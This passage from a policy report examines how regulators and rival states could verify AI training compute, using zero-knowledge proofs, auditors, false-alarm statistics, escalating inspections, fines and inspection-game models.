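Most of the saving comes from the sampling in the last stage. For a typical matrix multiplication, the program checks 4,605 randomly chosen results out of many millions. If 1% of the results are false, the chance of missing all the false ones is about 10⁻²⁰. For a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3, sampling makes the proof roughly 100,000 times smaller than one that covers every result.

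The network tap is essential because without it a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. So even this design depends on some trusted hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer a device that the auditor owns, but would accept a network card with signed software as an early substitute. The card would be weaker against a well-resourced cheat.

### Three kinds of proof

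The developer makes a "genesis proof" once, before the main run. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset, and the developer proves that it ran one full training step on them as specified. Without this proof, the specification could describe a program that the developer never intended to run.

Step proofs show that the sampled parts of the run followed the specification and agree with the chain and the network traffic. The auditor can ask for them during training, or afterwards if the developer keeps enough records.

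An "ex-ante attestation" holds the developer to a promise it made before training. If the promise is a compute limit, the proof for each training step adds that step's operations to a running total and checks that the total is still within the limit. A developer could also promise that it won't use reinforcement learning, or that a public classifier would flag no more than a certain share of its data.

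### What the proofs would cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the costs for a $100 million run of the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making every calculation exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Slowdown measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Hashing during the run | $0.5–1.5 million | Projection from early tests |
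| Audit of a compute limit only | $15,000–25,000 | Calculation |
| Mixed audit, including 10 proofs of full steps | $326,000 | Calculation |
| 500 to 1,000 proofs of full steps | $7–14 million | Calculation |

The claim that the overhead on training would be a single-digit percentage is based on the first two items, although together they come to between 2% and 10%. The measured slowdown also rose with the length of the training texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. Meta split individual layers between chips, but the test did not. The researchers write that making this split repeatable with current software could add 6 to 10% to the time per step, although they expect the actual effect to be small and propose new software to remove it.

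Proving one full training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. The mixed audit is cheap because it includes few of these proofs. If 1% of the steps were false, ten full-step proofs would have only a 10% chance of covering a false step. The audit's 10,000 smaller checks would help, but each examines only a single operation. A thousand full-step proofs would almost certainly find a false step but would cost 14% of the training budget.

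The proof system is still a plan. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a whole language model in the chips' own arithmetic. Their first goal is to do this for a model with one million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than Meta's. They list this as one of 13 open problems and call it the riskiest part of the project, because failure would mean redesigning the whole method.

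They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips. That would be mid-2029, counting from publication, if researchers made coordinated progress on the open problems. The paper makes a good case for funding this research, but its title overstates the evidence. For now, Cankaya seems right to prefer building sealed environments first and switching to zero-knowledge proofs if they mature.

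The design also covers only the pre-training of dense models. It would need extensions for mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres, so it couldn't yet handle a model like DeepSeek-V3. Faulty chips are another difficulty, because the researchers expect between 100 and 1,000 undetected hardware errors in a run of ten million GPU-hours. If a check landed on one of these errors, an honest developer would look dishonest, and a dishonest developer could try to pass off deliberate changes as hardware errors.

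### Proving that a run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose a developer wants to prove that it trained a dense model with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the California and New York laws. The model has 500 billion parameters and was trained for one million steps of 30 million tokens each. The parameter method gives 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per step and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the whole run.

| Fact | True value | What the auditor sees |
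|---|---|---|
| Promised limit | 10²⁶ FLOP | The number |
| Training steps | 1 million | The number, which the network tap can confirm |
| Total compute | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The number in the current design, though a yes or no would be enough |
| Parameters | 500 billion | A hash, and a rough idea of the model's scale |
| Training text | 30 trillion tokens | A hash |
| Architecture | The full specification | A hash, and the number of layers |

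The design Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe makes the running total public. An auditor could divide it by the number of steps to get the compute per step, but couldn't tell whether the model was larger and processed less text per step or smaller and processed more. To hide the total as well, the developer could probably commit to it with a hash and prove only that it was below the limit.

The auditor also has to rule out the main ways of understating the compute. If the model were wider than specified, its parameters wouldn't fit the committed structure, and opening part of that structure inside a proof would expose the mismatch. Extra layers would show up as inconsistent intermediate results and additional network traffic. If the developer ran extra steps, the tap would record more exchanges than the chain contains. If it trained on twice as much text as it declared, about half the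 steps would use text from outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If it trained on only 10% more text than it declared, the same confidence would take 49 checks.

None of these checks shows that the starting parameters were untrained, so the proof would miss any compute already used to train them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this problem to a later version. Choi and colleagues' method of generating the starting parameters from a committed seed might solve it, if the developer could prove that step without revealing the seed.

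California also counts later fine-tuning, so in this example the developer has 10²⁵ FLOP left for all later training. Because the design can't yet cover reinforcement learning, the regulator would have to check it another way, for example with the cloud company's chip records or in a sealed environment.

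## Choosing the auditor, the tolerated error and the response to a discrepancy

A proof or a meter reading gives little assurance unless someone independent of the developer examines it and can act on the result. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' own compute figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

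### Who does the checking

The possible verifiers differ in what they can see, how well they understand it and who can put pressure on them.

| Verifier | Access | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor the company hires | Whatever the contract allows | Good with accounts, uneven with AI clusters | Weak, because the client can hire someone else next year |
| Licensed auditor | Set by law | At least the minimum for a licence | Better, because the auditor could lose the licence |
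| Evaluator embedded in the company | Daily contact with staff and systems | Often high | Mixed, because the company is also the host |
| Regulator | Legal powers, including over third parties | Often short of specialists | Independent of the company, but open to political pressure |
| Foreign inspector | Only what the treaty allows | Depends on the state | Independent of the developer, but may also be a spy |

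A licence doesn't fully solve the problem of payment, because developers who can choose among the licence holders may give less work to an auditor known for asking awkward questions. A regulator could instead assign the auditors itself and pay them from a levy on all developers.

An embedded evaluator has time to learn which questions to ask. METR's review of Anthropic, for example, produced findings that an outsider would have struggled to reach. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may come to accept the staff's explanations too easily, which is a reason to rotate the evaluators.

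A regulator can get records from cloud companies, though in the United States the Constitution may limit how. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, warns that courts may treat a cloud company as a government agent if it has no purpose of its own for monitoring customers' data. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, could then apply. The article suggests that customers may have less protection for usage figures than for encrypted content. A regulator therefore probably takes less legal risk by asking for billing records, which the cloud company keeps anyway, than by asking the company to look inside its customers' jobs.

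### What the audits of 2026 would examine

The most detailed American audit proposal of 2026 is a June discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would require large frontier developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. The auditors would check whether the company was following its published safety plan, so they would have to examine a compute figure only if the plan depended on one. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department, but Fist and colleagues describe them as summaries of catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models.

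Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but they will cover compute only if auditors are required to examine it. California's auditor registry can help people find an auditor, but it doesn't determine what the auditor examines.

According to the Associated Press, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedded third-party evaluators and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could compare the company's compute report with its workload log, but only if the company agreed to make that part of the evaluator's job.

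Another gap in audit laws with a compute threshold is that no auditor visits a developer that wrongly classifies its model as below the threshold. To catch such cases, a regulator would need the power to audit some developers that report being just under the threshold.

### Reading an alarm

Any check makes two kinds of error. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), a study of inspection as a game, calls the chance of a false alarm α and the chance of missing a violation β. Suppose both are 5% and 2% of compute reports are false. Out of 10,000 reports, the results would be:

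| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Honest reports | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | **680** | **9,320** | **10,000** |

Only 190 of the 680 flagged reports, or 28%, are false. The check catches nearly all the cheating, but a regulator that fined every flagged developer would fine more than two honest developers for each dishonest one.

Flagged reports are still worth investigating, but a regulator should do that before it punishes anyone. Few companies train frontier models, so a regulator might receive 100 reports a year and flag about seven, two of them false. It could easily investigate all seven. If a regulator applied a second check with the same error rates to the 680 flagged reports in the table, about 180 false reports and 25 honest ones would fail again, so 88% of the reports that failed twice would be false. The two checks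 together would miss about 20 of the 200 false reports.

The second check helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first check's. Two estimates that assume the same utilisation will both be wrong if that assumption is wrong. A meter reading followed by a cloud company's chip log would be a better pair.

How strongly an alarm suggests cheating also depends on how likely the verifier thought cheating was beforehand. A state that had put the chance at 50% would raise it to 95% after the same alarm. Two governments could therefore see the same sensor reading and disagree about whether it showed cheating. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) lists avoiding worst-case thinking first among the lessons of nuclear verification for AI. If rivals agreed in advance what evidence would count as a breach, they would have less room to interpret each alarm according to their suspicions.

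### From a written question to an inspection

Since most first alarms will be false, the response should begin with something cheap and become more intrusive only if the discrepancy remains. In the earlier example, a developer declared 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but the site's electricity use suggested 1.7 × 10²⁵. A regulator could proceed like this:

1. It sends a written query asking how the developer reached its figure, and orders it to preserve its records. The developer might explain that its chips repeated some calculations to save memory.
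2. It asks for the records behind that explanation, such as the utilisation log, and compares them with any hashes the developer committed earlier.
3. It obtains records of the same 30 days from the cloud company, the utility or the chip seller.
4. It has an auditor repeat a random sample of the training, in a sealed environment if the developer won't release the model.
5. It inspects the site, counts the chips and interviews staff separately.
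6. It makes a finding, hears the developer's reply and decides on a penalty.

The regulator can stop as soon as the numbers agree, and most cases should end in the first three steps. The first letter warns a dishonest developer, but the damage is limited because the developer sent hashes before the query. If a whistleblower reports that someone is deleting files, the regulator should go straight to the site.

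Each step also needs a deadline. A regulator that spent a month on each one could easily reach its finding after the model was finished. That may be acceptable if the aim is to punish a false report, but it is too late to stop a dangerous run.

### Fines and the chance of being caught

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request, as well as for breaking the underlying rules. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue for the first half of 2026 alone would be about $490 million.

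American penalties for false statements are smaller or don't clearly apply to compute. California's frontier AI law sets a penalty of up to $1 million for misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Anthropic earned that much about every 16 minutes in early 2026. A false FLOP figure also may not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. The June federal draft would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for a violation lasting a year.

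Whether a fine deters anyone depends on how likely the developer is to pay it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the condition for a company to comply with a data protection rule:

k < ρ × (F + L)

Here k is the cost of compliance, ρ is the chance of detection, F is the fine and L can stand for other losses, such as customers who leave. Suppose that reporting a model honestly would cost a developer €50 million, mostly because of a delayed launch. If its turnover is €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, and a detection chance of just over 8% is enough to make honest reporting the less expensive choice, even without other losses. If its turnover is €100 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, which wouldn't be enough on its own even if detection were certain.

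Raising the fine can also lead the auditor to audit less, while the rate of compliance stays the same. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites this result from inspection games, where it is called the "paradox of penalties". In the example, doubling the large company's fine to €1.2 billion would halve the detection chance needed to deter it, so an auditor trying to save money could do half as many checks. The amount of cheating that remains depends on what an audit costs the auditor and what exposing a false report is worth to it. If those figures are €1 million and €20 million, audits pay only while more than 5% of reports are false, whatever the fine. Legislators can prevent this by fixing the number of audits in law, as the six-monthly schedule in the June draft would have done.

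The quality of each audit matters too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a deficiency in an examined control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three yearly audits, but three years is a long time to wait for a check on a training run. The book concludes that better detection and targeting matter more than additional auditors, because automated checks cost little. They may cost little, but perfect detection would raise the yearly chance only to 40%, while examining 16 controls would raise it to 64%.

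The chance of detection is hard to fix in advance because developers can change how they work in response to monitoring. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model from RAND that considers BLOOM, a language model trained with 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. In theory, a developer could present such a run as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP, each too small to attract attention. According to Ansari's account of the analysis, identity checks on cloud customers could still apply to the smaller jobs because they don't depend on a compute threshold. Another suggestion in the analysis is to look at the share of a chip's instructions that multiply numbers and add the results, which is a sign of AI work. Unless cloud companies pool their reports, as Seferis and Fist propose, a regulator that watched for single large jobs would have a detection rate that developers could set by splitting their runs.

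### Three inspections or seven

Rival states can't fine each other, so they have to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this question in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided some assurance, but they would also have created opportunities for spying. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

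A simple calculation shows how much four more inspections a year could improve the chance of catching a violation. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a game by Dresher in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a longer series of periods, while the other side counts the visits and chooses when to cheat. If the inspector has used every visit by June, cheating in July is safe, so the timing has to stay unpredictable to the end. Suppose a violation lasts one month and a visit in that month always exposes it. With the best random timing, three visits a year would catch it 25% of the time and seven would catch it 58% of the time. These percentages aren't estimates for the test ban, because the 1963 inspections would have responded to suspicious tremors instead of taking place on random dates. A government would also still have to decide whether 58% is enough. Daley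 describes both three and seven inspections as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much detection an agreement to pause AI development might need. In the example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a secret advance that its rival doesn't answer at 3.2. A country caught cheating ends up in the open race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of detection p satisfies:

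(1 − p) × 3.2 + p × 1.0 = 2.5

This gives p of about 32%, which is surprisingly low, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. At the costs Gan assumes, the most monitoring they would accept gives a 49% chance of detecting a secret advance within the 12 months available to respond. Raising that chance to 95% would take about four and a half times as much monitoring. The time to respond also shrinks, from 12 months at the start to under six after two years, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause and a country that cheated could catch up faster. In the example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months.

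Gan invented the payoffs for illustration, and the result depends heavily on them. If an unanswered secret advance were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the required detection chance would be 83%, far more than the countries would pay for. The model also assumes that every alarm is true. With real sensors, a false alarm could restart a race that neither side wanted. The follow-up checks described above would therefore matter even more between states than within one country, but they would use up some of the time available to respond.

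Past arms control agreements didn't require certainty about compliance. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, relied on data exchanges and on inspections of only part of each arsenal. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* argues from this that a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle to AI arms control than the technology. Ansari proposes a similar standard for monitoring hardware, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under it, a state may be able to defeat a device on its own soil, but tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

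### When better monitoring exposes more

Daley argues that better technology could make some of these disputes worse. The same records that show whether a training run stayed below a limit could also reveal how quickly a country can bring its chips into use, where it has shortages and which sites do national security work. As software gets better at detecting forbidden runs, it will also get better at extracting this kind of information from harmless-looking data, including data that a rival stored years earlier. A state that fears this will release less, so its rival will be less certain, and politicians who oppose the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more access.

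How serious this is depends on how closely the monitored activity is mixed with legitimate work. Daley borrows a comparison from political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI cluster is as visible as a silo from outside, but it may serve customers, researchers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

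Inspectors have sometimes been able to measure only what they needed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) explains that inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures. The article argues that a model's behaviour has no comparable physical signal, which is a good objection to a treaty about what models may do. Compute does leave physical traces, but as earlier sections showed, a measurement narrow enough to protect secrets can also leave room for hidden work. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to check what the monitors collected and kept, but admits that nobody knows whether this is possible against a determined state.

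He therefore considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would tell each other before starting any training run above a set size and let monitors observe it. Neither would have to stop training. A joint secretariat would receive a narrow set of records, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if they didn't match. This agreement can tolerate more error than a cap, because if one country's run went undetected, the other would lose some warning but wouldn't be held back while its rival moved ahead. Advance notice could also spare both governments an expensive emergency response to a run they had misunderstood.

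Daley's argument depends on both sides doubting that a short lead would become permanent. If the leader expected a few months' advantage to be decisive, it would have little reason to give any warning, just as the agreement in Gan's model fails when the prize for cheating is large enough. Nobody can yet tell whether a short lead would be decisive, and that uncertainty may itself make some warning attractive to both countries.

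The two governments have so far agreed to much less. According to the American account of the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, there will be a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* points out that neither comes with verification or enforcement, and suggests judging them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding. Either government could still use the channel to ask about an unexplained cluster, as the regulator did in its first letter, before either had agreed to an inspection.
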